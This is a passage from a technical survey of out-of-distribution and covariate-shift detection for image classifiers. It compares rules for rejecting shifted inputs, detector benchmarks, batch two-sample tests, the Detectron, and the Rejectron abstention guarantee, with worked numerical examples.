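Most of the results on corrupted images don't depend on the stricter assumption. To measure accuracy, calibration or a Brier score, a tester only needs labels that are correct for the task. Half of the smudges are 3s, so a classifier that gives each smudge a 50% chance of being a 3 is calibrated on them, even though nobody could tell which ones are 3s. The 2019 finding that ensembles did better than single networks on blurred photographs therefore holds whether or not the blurring counts as covariate shift.

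Conclusions about why a classifier failed are less secure. A drop in accuracy may reflect lost information, and overconfidence may reflect a change in p(y|x) that the classifier could not have learned. Methods that use importance weights are affected most, because they rely directly on equal conditionals and shared support. In the coin-flip example, p(x) doesn't change, so every weight is 1, and the weighted estimate of the classifier's accuracy stays at 80% when the true figure is 57.5%.

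## Whether to reject a shifted input or classify it

A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but that doesn't settle what to do with it. The classifier can answer, or a detector can reject the photograph and pass it to a person. Researchers disagree about which inputs a detector should reject, and they have tested detectors under three different rules:

- The class rule rejects an input only if it belongs to a new class.
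- The shift rule also rejects inputs of known classes if they have changed in a way that makes predictions unsafe.
- The error rule rejects whatever this particular classifier gets wrong.

All three rules count inputs from new classes as rejects. They differ on shifted inputs from known classes and on ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

### The case for each rule

The class rule follows most directly from covariate shift. If p(y|x) hasn't changed, the best answer for a shifted input is the same as before, and rejecting the input may waste a correct prediction. Yang, Zhou and Liu turned this idea into a test in 2022 and called it full-spectrum OOD detection. The tester mixes ordinary and shifted images of known classes, and the detector has to separate the whole mixture from images of new classes. If a share s of the mixture is shifted, then

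$$\text{AUROC} = (1-s)\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + s\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

where each A is the AUROC for separating that part of the mixture from the new classes. A detector with 0.90 for ordinary images and 0.60 for shifted ones would get 0.75 on an even mixture. If a detector treats blur as unusual, its score goes down.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD with a related aim. They wanted new classes photographed in much the same style as the old ones, so that a detector couldn't score well just by responding to a difference in style.

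The weakness of the class rule is that it accepts inputs the classifier gets wrong. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao tested a standard ResNet-50 on sketches of ImageNet classes. The rule would accept all of these sketches, but the model classified only 24.1% of them correctly.

Medical images provide a good argument for the shift rule. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink. The patient's records don't show whether a photograph contains ink, so a detector has to find it in the image. A doctor who knows that ink makes the classifier less reliable, but not which answers are wrong because of it, has reason to set aside every photograph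 with ink.

A change in the inputs can also matter in itself. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of AI-generated images and gradual changes in sensor or healthcare data. A hospital would want to know that a scanner's output is drifting even if the classifier still performs well.

But the shift rule needs a boundary between normal variation and shift, and nobody has a principled one. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) write in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that what counts as an outlier is "highly subjective" for covariate shifts. Anthony and colleagues accept that no fixed boundary exists and define the shifted inputs separately for each experiment.

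Averly and Chao's error rule accepts an input if the classifier's answer f(x) equals the true label y and rejects it otherwise, so it doesn't need this boundary. A robust classifier should then accept a blurred photograph that a weaker one should reject. The other two rules are special cases of the error rule, but real classifiers don't meet the conditions for either. The class rule agrees with the error rule if the classifier gets every image of a known class right. The shift rule agrees with it if the classifier gets every ordinary image right and every shifted one wrong.

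Jaeger and colleagues add that the stated purpose of most OOD detection research is to catch a classifier's failures, but the usual test is whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. A detector scores higher on this test if it accepts in-distribution images, even those the classifier gets wrong.

Under the error rule, though, whether an input should be rejected can depend on luck. In the earlier example of 80 identical smudges, half were blurred 3s and half were blurred 8s. A classifier that calls every smudge an 8 gets 40 right, so a detector should accept those 40 and reject the rest. Because the smudges are identical, no detector can do this better than chance. A detector that follows the error rule also gives an engineer no warning of a failing camera until the classifier starts making mistakes.

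### Six inputs and three sets of scores

Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, and we show it six images. One detector treats an image as unusual when the classifier's confidence is low. Another does so when the image's features lie far from the training data. The numbers are made up.

| Image | Answer | Confidence | Distance | Class rule | Shift rule | Error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
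| Clear cat | cat | 0.97 | 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Clear dog | cat | 0.58 | 2 | accept | accept | reject |
| Blurred cat | cat | 0.90 | 5 | accept | reject | accept |
| Blurred dog | cat | 0.65 | 6 | accept | reject | reject |
| Sketch of a dog | dog | 0.80 | 7 | accept | reject | accept |
| Clear fox | dog | 0.72 | 4 | reject | reject | reject |

The detectors' AUROCs depend on which images they are supposed to reject:

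| Detector | Class rule | Shift rule | Error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distance | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Confidence is perfect under the error rule because all three wrong answers have lower confidence than all three right ones. Under the shift rule it does no better than chance, because the clear dog should be accepted but has the lowest confidence. This fits Li and colleagues' objection that uncertainty about a label isn't evidence of where an input came from. The distance detector is perfect under the shift rule and worse than chance under the other two.

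Now suppose retraining corrects the classifier's answer for the blurred dog and changes nothing else, including the confidences. Under the class and shift rules, neither detector's score changes. Under the error rule, the confidence detector's AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.88, even though the system as a whole has improved. It falls because the blurred dog now counts as an image to accept but has lower confidence than the fox.

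Jaeger and colleagues point out this problem and recommend a different measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). It comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, sometimes with a guaranteed limit on their error rate. For n inputs sorted from highest to lowest confidence, it is roughly

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(\text{error rate among the } k \text{ most confident answers}\bigr)$$

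A lower AURC is better. Before retraining, the six error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, so the AURC is 0.19. Afterwards they are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5 and 2/6, and the AURC is 0.13. The measure now improves along with the system. However, a low AURC may come from an accurate classifier, a good detector or both, so Jaeger and colleagues keep the classifier's design and training fixed where they can when they compare detectors.

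### Shifted images of known classes

To find out which rule a detector follows most closely, a tester has to vary class and style separately. Long and colleagues did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They split each image's features into a part that reflects its category and a part that reflects everything else, and used the first to measure semantic shift and the second to measure covariate shift. They then grouped test images by the degree of each shift, and added generated images to cover a wider range of styles. Most detectors got much better as the semantic shift increased, as the class rule requires. But some also treated images with a large covariate shift as OOD, and GradNorm depended less on semantic shift than the other methods did.

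The ImageNet-OOD experiments were less favourable to the class rule. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. On the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, recent detectors had very little advantage over maximum softmax probability.

Averly and Chao measured how often a detector accepts shifted images of known classes. They used maximum softmax probability and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. The last column of the table is the share of images the detector accepted minus the share the classifier got right, which is the smallest possible share of images that were both accepted and wrong.

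| Images and classifier | Right | Accepted | Accepted but wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 93.9% | 21.5% |
| Sketches, ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 65.7% | 41.6% |
| Artistic renditions, ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% | 35.4% |
| Artistic renditions, largest CLIP model | 87.7% | 96.1% | 8.4% |

The two rows for artistic renditions (paintings, cartoons and the like) show that which detector is better depends on the rule. Under the shift rule, the CLIP model's detector is worse, since it missed 96.1% of the shifted images and ResNet-50's missed 71.6%. Under the class rule, CLIP's detector is better because it accepted more of these images. The error rule also favours CLIP, because at most 12.3% of its answers were wrong, whereas ResNet-50 accepted and misclassified at least 35.4% of the images. Averly and Chao conclude that neither accepting nor rejecting all shifted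 images makes sense, and these figures support that conclusion.

Gabetni and colleagues tested detectors under the shift rule alone. Their task was to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from shifted images of the same classes, using a vision transformer. Besides ImageNet-V2, corrupted images and artistic renditions, they used GenImage, in which generative models have redrawn the ImageNet classes. These are some of their AUROCs:

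| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | Corrupted | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.575 | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.670 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Nearest training images | 0.583 | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.860 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.579 | 0.560 | 0.763 | 0.871 |
| DisCoPatch (supervised) | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.777 | 0.720 |

On the two sets closest to ImageNet, most of the 14 unsupervised methods had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.59. On artistic renditions, the best feature-based methods reached 0.85 to 0.87. Twelve methods designed to find anomalies did no better on ImageNet-V2, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

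If the purpose is to detect a shift, 0.58 on ImageNet-V2 is a failure. It is also avoidable, because DisCoPatch, which learns from examples of shifted images, got 0.906, so the two sets of photographs differ detectably. If the purpose is to flag only new classes, 0.58 is close to ideal, because new photographs of known classes should get the same scores as old ones, and ViM's 0.871 on renditions is the bad result. Both numbers are of little use under the error rule, because they measure how well ordinary images are separated from shifted ones, not right answers from wrong ones.

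### Learning a shift from unlabelled images

Gabetni and colleagues wanted to detect small shifts without labelled examples of them. They used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a detector on images known to be ordinary (the "positives") and an unlabelled mix of ordinary and shifted images.

Their method, S-PUNA, uses features from the middle of the network, where they found ordinary and shifted images easiest to separate. It first provisionally labels a small number of pool images, marking those closest to the training data "ordinary" and those furthest away "shifted". It then compares every remaining image's distance to both groups, adds the clearest cases to each, and repeats. When it stops, a small network learns to tell the two groups apart.

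S-PUNA has to stop before too many ordinary images end up in the shifted group. It stops when the group's spectral entropy, which is high when the features vary about equally in many directions, begins to fall. A small number of ordinary images doesn't always lower this entropy, although Gabetni and colleagues state a lemma that it does. Suppose the features of both groups have variance 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the group averages differ by 3 in the second direction. If 10% of the shifted group are ordinary images, its variances become 10 and 1.81, and the entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.43. The stopping rule may work well on real features, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

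When half the images in a pool had shifted, S-PUNA had an average AUROC of 0.979 on the sets close to ImageNet and 0.985 on the more distant ones. When only 5% had shifted, the average over all sets fell to 0.916, which is still high.

However, a detector trained on one shift often missed another. When trained on corrupted images, S-PUNA had an AUROC of only 0.568 on generated ones. When trained on generated images, its AUROC was 0.897 on ImageNet-V2 but 0.726 on corrupted images. It is therefore more useful for finding a shift already present in the pool than for guarding against shifts in general. A user who follows the class rule would have no reason to reject the inputs it finds.

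### When known and new classes are both corrupted

Fog affects both the objects a driving system knows and those it doesn't. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore corrupted known and new classes in the same way, at the highest standard strength. They followed the class rule, so the detector had to accept a foggy car and reject a foggy unknown object. The table gives average AUROCs for a network trained on ImageNet and tested with five sets of new images.

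| Detector | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| ViM | 0.876 | 0.303 |
| Nearest training images | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis score, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| DART (their method) | 0.961 | 0.891 |

The 11 detectors that rely on statistics from the training data had an average AUROC of about 0.5 on corrupted images, and five of them scored below 0.5. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.263, which means it ranked the known object as more unusual than the unknown one in about three quarters of pairs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to corruption changing the features so that the training statistics no longer describe them.

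Under the class rule, an AUROC of 0.263 is a serious failure. Under the shift rule, every image in this test should be rejected, so it doesn't matter how a detector ranks the two groups. A detector that responded only to the corruption would have an AUROC of about 0.5 here, even if it flagged every image.

DART adapts to the corruption during testing, without labels and without changing the classifier. It assumes that known and new objects remain separable along some direction in the features, and that this direction moves as conditions change. It keeps two points, called prototypes, which stand for the average features of known and new classes, and updates them as follows:

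1. In the first batch, it splits the images by their maximum softmax probability and averages the features on each side to get the two prototypes.
2. In each later batch, it scores every image by its distances to the known prototype, d_K, and to the new one, d_N:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d_K}{d_K + d_N}$$

3. It splits the batch at the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones, discards outliers, and averages the features on each side.
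4. It moves each prototype part of the way towards its new average.

An image at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the new one scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so it looks familiar. DART computes this score at several layers of the network and averages the results, because blur and noise affect different layers. It also checks regularly whether the prototypes have swapped, by comparing them with the images the classifier is most confident about. Without this check, one early mistake could reverse all later scores.

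DART's results depend on what the batches contain. In the main experiments, half the images in each batch came from new classes, usually from a single dataset. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five sets of new images, DART's AUROC fell to 0.681. They argue that such a mixture is unlikely in practice, since a car's camera, for example, won't record medical scans. They also report that DART still works when only 1% of images are new, if a special initialization has first set the prototypes well. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, DART had an AUROC of 0.777, while OODD, another method that adapts during testing, had 0.836.

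Even a perfect DART would not satisfy the error rule, because it would accept every corrupted image of a known class, including those the classifier gets wrong. Strong corruption causes many such errors.

### Ink on skin photographs

The shift rule requires detectors to catch harmful changes, but Anthony and colleagues found that whether they do can depend on something as minor as ink colour. They report that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink on skin photographs, even though red ink looks more like a lesion and might be expected to be harder to detect. They call this pattern the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit.

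Only 22 photographs in the ink comparison had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. But Anthony and colleagues also had thousands of photographs with colour charts. They recoloured red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave charts of other colours the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors again did better when the chart's colour was similar to a lesion's, so other differences between the photographs don't fully explain the effect.

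An experiment with chest x-rays tested the cause more directly. The classifier was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in x-rays, and the shifted images contained a small added square. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers trained new classifiers on images with darkened hearts, the score detected dark squares better. How easily the score detected a square therefore depended on the features the classifier had learned to use.

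Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors, and most were worse at finding marks that didn't resemble the lesion than marks that did. The AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors that use the network's internal features, compared with 1.5 points for those that use its output. This is probably because colour changes move the features in directions that already vary a lot in the training data. The Mahalanobis score divides by that variation, so it counts a large change in colour as a small distance. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap between the two kinds of mark for several methods. Training with randomly altered colours helped some methods and made others worse.

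These AUROCs are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's best settings separately for each kind of mark. A hospital can't do this for marks it hasn't seen. The choice of layer alone could remove the advantage of red ink.

A low AUROC for black or purple ink is dangerous for a hospital that follows the shift rule, because the ink lowers accuracy and is hard to detect. Under the class rule, the detector should ignore the ink, because the lesion is still either malignant or benign. The remedy for the lower accuracy is then to train the classifier on photographs with ink. Under the error rule, the detector should reject the photographs that the classifier gets wrong and keep the rest, but an AUROC for detecting ink doesn't show whether it can.

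### Finding the classifier's mistakes

Averly and Chao compared five detectors and found that the simplest, maximum softmax probability, was the best at rejecting wrong answers on ordinary images, whichever classifier they used. It was also generally the best on shifted images. No detector was clearly the best on new classes.

They also suggest a better way to set the threshold. Testers usually choose one that accepts 95% of ordinary images, but under the error rule they have no reason to accept images the classifier gets wrong. Accepting 95% of the *correctly classified* images allows a stricter threshold, because wrong answers tend to have lower scores. For ResNet-50, this helped all five detectors reject new classes, and maximum softmax probability improved the most.

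Another of their findings is less secure. They report that the more accurate a classifier is on shifted images, the better detectors separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that are accepted). A useless detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy a, so its F1 score is

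$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

If correct predictions are the positive class, accepting every input gives an F1 of 0.39 for the ResNet-50 that got 24.1% of sketches right and 0.93 for the CLIP model that got 87.7% of renditions right. F1 therefore tends to rise with accuracy even if detection doesn't improve.

Jaeger and colleagues' comparison uses AURC and covers more kinds of shift. They tested on corrupted images, new classes, and unfamiliar members of known classes, such as a new kind of ape for a classifier of apes and bears. The table gives results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, and a lower AURC is better.

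| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unfamiliar members of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.238 | 0.219 |

In the study, maximum softmax probability or a version of it averaged over dropout samples was the best or nearly the best method in every setting except new classes, the only setting where the Mahalanobis score was better. None of the more elaborate methods beat these simple ones over the full range of shifts.

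Some earlier comparisons may also have underrated the simple detector because of rounding. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident network's probabilities can round to exactly 1, which makes them impossible to rank. This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. With 64 bits, the AUROC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones rose from 0.859 to 0.949.

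Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, show most clearly why one detector can't suit every rule. They trained no detectors of their own, but ran 21 existing ones on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all with the same architecture and the same ImageNet training data but different training methods. All the OOD images were from new classes or were synthetic. For three detectors, they report separate AUROCs for ordinary images that the classifier got right and wrong:

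| Detector | Right vs wrong answers | Right answers vs OOD images | Wrong answers vs OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest training images | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM uses statistics of the features at many layers. It separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so it is useless for catching errors on ordinary images. Under the class rule this is a strength, because a dog mistaken for a cat is still a known animal, and GRAM separates such images from OOD ones as well as it separates other ordinary images. Maximum softmax probability has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its 0.677 means that it often confuses misclassified ordinary images with OOD ones, which is a fault under the class rule but harmless under the error rule, where both should be rejected.

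Krumpl and colleagues found that OOD detection improves with classifier accuracy only up to a point. Among models less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which gets 76.2% of ImageNet images right, AUROC rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate models, it fell slightly on average (−0.08) but much more for some detectors. Some training methods, such as those that blend images together, raise accuracy but compress the features, which makes OOD images overlap more with familiar ones. Many researchers expect a more accurate classifier to make detection easier, and Averly and Chao recommend improving the classifier for this reason. But they had also noticed that a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe was more accurate but worse at detection.

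The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between detector and model explained 21%, more than the choice of detector or model did alone. A detector's published score may therefore not apply to a classifier trained differently.

Changing the architecture can matter even more. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested a detector called ASH-S on ImageNet and new classes. Its AUROC was 0.897 with a ResNet-50 and 0.227 with a vision transformer. ASH-S is designed to keep only a network's largest activations and enlarge them. It multiplies them by e^r, where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of those it keeps. If it keeps the first two of the activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, r is 10/7 and those two grow about fourfold. The activations that ASH-S uses can't be negative in a ResNet, so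 r is always at least 1. In a vision transformer they can be negative. For 4, 3, −2 and −6, r is −1/7, so ASH-S shrinks the first two.

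## What unlabelled test inputs can establish

The detectors in the previous section test one input at a time. People who run a classifier often have a batch of new inputs, such as a month of x-rays, long before anyone has labelled them. A batch can reveal changes that no single input can, but it can't show that a shift is a covariate shift.

Suppose each input is either a or b, the two are equally common in training, and the label is always 0 for a and 1 for b. Among the test inputs, 80% are b. This is covariate shift if the labels still follow the old rule, but not if every b now has the label 0. Neither the distribution of the labelled training data nor that of the unlabelled test inputs differs between these two cases, so any procedure that uses only these data will report covariate shift with the same probability c in both. It is wrong with probability 1 − c if the old rule holds, and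 with probability c if the rule has changed. The two error rates add up to 1 however many test inputs there are, so the procedure is no better than tossing a coin.

A change in p(x) may also come from label shift. In the clinic example, either covariate shift or label shift could explain the rise in fever from 26% to 32% of patients.

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If 90% of the new patients had a fever, a change in the proportion of sick patients couldn't explain it, because even among the sick, only 80% had a fever in the old data. Unlabelled inputs can never rule out covariate shift, since any p(x) can be combined with the old p(y|x). Ruling out label shift doesn't confirm covariate shift, because p(y|x) and p(x|y) may both have changed.

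With some labelled test data, one can test the assumption directly. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measure each kind of change by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution, and use the identity

$$\text{KL}_{x,y} = \text{KL}_{x} + \text{KL}_{y|x} = \text{KL}_{y} + \text{KL}_{x|y}$$

For the crowded clinic, the total divergence is 0.153, all of it in KL_x. When the disease becomes twice as common, the total is 0.044, with 0.009 in KL_x and 0.035 in KL_{y|x}, so only about a fifth of that change is visible in the temperatures.

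To test whether p(y|x) has changed, Maia Polo and colleagues replace the test labels with random draws from an estimate of p(y|x) and check whether the real labels give an unusually large divergence. The rate of false alarms depends on how good that estimate is.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two collections of inputs could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One feverish patient is no evidence of a shift at a clinic where 26% of patients had a fever before. A large batch can provide evidence, because random variation in the share of feverish patients shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the batch size. If the true share has risen to 32%, the difference is 6 percentage points whatever the batch size, but the standard deviation of the observed share under the old rate falls from about 6 points for 50 patients to 1.4 points for 1,000. A test with a 5%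 false-alarm rate would detect the rise in about a quarter of batches of 50 and in over 99% of batches of 1,000.

Images have thousands of pixels, so there is no single share to compare. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. The best method overall took the class probabilities from the classifier already in use. For each class, they applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. Ten classes require ten tests, so to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or less, they reported a shift only if at least one p-value was below 0.5%.

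They tried this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of trials in which the test detected a shift, averaged over versions in which the shift affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images.

| Shift | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Strong noise | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
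| Images of one class removed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Across all the simulated shifts, the detection rate rose from 0.19 with 10 images to 0.79 with 10,000. For tests on the raw pixels, it rose from 0.03 to 0.72. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones, a popular alternative, did badly with 100 images or fewer.

The last row of the table shows a label shift. The same test detects it, and the alarm looks the same as for a change caused by noise.

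An alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier has got worse. In one dataset, the training photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the test photographs from another. The statistical test detected the difference, but accuracy didn't fall. Rabanser and colleagues even found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the training 6s lean slightly to the right.

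One way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to label the new inputs that look least like the old ones and check the classifier's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, though accuracy on the most unusual inputs may well be lower than on the rest.

### Classifiers trained to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect harmful shifts without any new labels. Their idea is that if several classifiers fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new inputs, the training data don't settle the answers there. Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

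1. Start with a copy g of the deployed classifier f. Train it further to predict the training labels and, as a secondary aim, to disagree with f on the new inputs.
2. Stop after a few passes, or earlier if accuracy on held-out training-distribution data falls by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the new inputs on which g and f now disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat until there are up to five such classifiers.
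4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one of them disagreed with f.
5. Run the whole procedure 100 times on batches of the same size from the training distribution. Raise an alarm if the share in step 4 is higher than in 95% of these runs.

With N classes and g_c(x) for the probability that g gives to class c, the training loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{\text{training}} -\log g_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{new}} \frac{-1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)} \log g_c(x)$$

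If f predicts "cat" and the other classes are dog and horse, the second term is smallest when g gives dog and horse a probability of 0.5 each. For m new inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(m + 1). They use a counting argument to show that disagreeing on the entire batch is then worth less than getting one more training example right.

Step 5 is essential because a large network can learn to disagree about any input. If training runs too long, the disagreement rate approaches 100% on both familiar and shifted inputs. Disagreement grows faster on shifted inputs, and that difference is the useful signal.

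A second version of the test averages the probabilities from f and the disagreeing classifiers, then compares the entropies of these averages on new and familiar inputs. This version usually did better than the first. The table gives the share of shifts this version detected in batches of 10 and 50 inputs, with false alarms held at 5%. The shifted data were a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, tissue slides from a new hospital, and heart disease records from other countries.

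| Test | CIFAR-10, 10 / 50 | Tissue, 10 / 50 | Heart, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy version | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.64 |
| Class probabilities, as above | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.46 |
| Classifier telling old from new | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.98 |

All three shifts were harmful. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 81% on the tissue slides. The Detectron had a striking advantage with 10 tissue slides, but with 10 CIFAR-10 images it did no better than an ordinary ensemble, given standard errors of about 0.05. The heart disease comparison isn't exact, because the Detectron used decision trees there and the ensemble used neural networks.

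Which shifts count as harmful depends on the kind of classifier. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of data whose true boundary is a quadratic curve. If the test uses only straight boundaries, the classifiers that fit the training data barely differ elsewhere, so the Detectron can miss a harmful shift. Classifiers with quadratic boundaries disagree only about inputs far from the training data, while those with more flexible boundaries also disagree about nearby inputs, so the test raises more alarms.

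### Is covariate shift the only identifiable shift?

Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged, so Ginsberg and colleagues are partly right when they write that covariate shift is the only type of distribution shift that can be identified without labels. But a detected change in p(x) may also come from label shift, as it did when one class lost some of its images. Maia Polo and colleagues note that, under some conditions, one can even estimate the new class proportions without labels. An analyst who does this has to assume label shift, much as one who reweights by inputs has to assume covariate shift.

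The Detectron's supporting theorem has a narrower conclusion than the claim. Take a classifier g that disagrees with f on some inputs, and count their disagreements on n fresh inputs from each distribution. If the two input distributions are equal, each count is equally likely to be the larger one, so the probability that the new inputs give more disagreements is half the probability that there is no tie. For n = 10, this is at most 0.41. A higher probability therefore proves that p(x) has changed. Labels for the new inputs appear nowhere in the argument. (The theorem also requires inputs that weren't used to train g. The Detectron trains and tests on the same small batch, so it relies on the 100 comparison runs instead.)

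In the heart disease data, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.85 on the original records and 0.42 on those from other countries, which is worse than guessing. The network may have extrapolated badly, or the relation between the recorded features and the disease may differ between the patient groups. A Detectron alarm is consistent with both explanations, but reweighting could help only with the first.

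The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either. Suppose the clinic's classifier answers "sick" or "healthy" according to temperature. A classifier that disagreed with it about feverish patients would get 100 more of the 260 feverish training patients wrong, so the training data rule out any disagreement. The disagreement version of the test therefore raises no alarm when the disease becomes twice as common, even though a feverish patient's risk rises from 31% to 50%.

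### Abstaining with a guarantee

The Detectron adapts an algorithm from a theory that makes a much stronger promise. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study classifiers that may abstain, and call their framework PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q of the inputs. The learner gets n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. It has to keep two quantities small:

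- err_Q, the probability that it answers a test input and gets it wrong.
- rej_P, the probability that it abstains on an input from the *training* distribution.

No method can promise few abstentions on Q, because if all the test inputs are unlike anything in training, abstaining on all of them may be the right response. A limit on rej_P, the abstention rate on P, prevents needless abstentions even though the classifier will face Q. The abstention rate on Q exceeds rej_P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The probability that a test input has an importance weight of at most 10 and the learner abstains on it is at most 10 × rej_P.

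The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier h to the training data. It then looks for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees on as many test inputs as possible, and it abstains wherever the two differ. It repeats this on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

Suppose the true label is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The training labels are 0 up to x = 4 and 1 from x = 6, and h puts the threshold at 5. Of 100 test inputs, 20 lie between 4 and 5 and 10 lie between 5 and 6. A threshold near 4 fits the training data as well as h does but changes 20 of h's predictions, so with ε at 5%, Rejectron abstains on inputs between 4 and 5. A threshold near 6 changes 10 more, so Rejectron abstains between 5 and 6 as well. Every threshold that fits the training data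 classifies the other 70 inputs as h does. If only three test inputs had fallen between 4 and 6, Rejectron would have classified them all and could have made up to three errors.

Rejectron stops only when h makes few errors on the test inputs it still answers. The proof uses the true rule f, which is in the family and agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs it still answered, f would disagree with h on each of those errors, so Rejectron could have chosen f and would not have stopped.

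For fresh inputs from both distributions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{err}_Q \le 2\varepsilon^*, \quad \text{rej}_P \le \varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

when Rejectron uses ε = ε*. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is, which equals 1 for thresholds. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits errors to 19% and needless abstentions to 9.4%. With a million examples of each kind, the limits are 2.2% and 1.1%. The error bound shrinks like √(d/n), more slowly than the d/n of ordinary learning without shift, and they prove that no learner can avoid this.

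The theorem holds for any P and Q, even if they don't overlap, so it doesn't need the support condition that reweighting does. But it requires that a single rule from the chosen family determine every training and test label, without noise. In the example, Rejectron confidently predicts 1 at x = 50, far from all the training data, because every threshold that fits the data gives 1 there. If the true rule were an interval, that prediction could be wrong.

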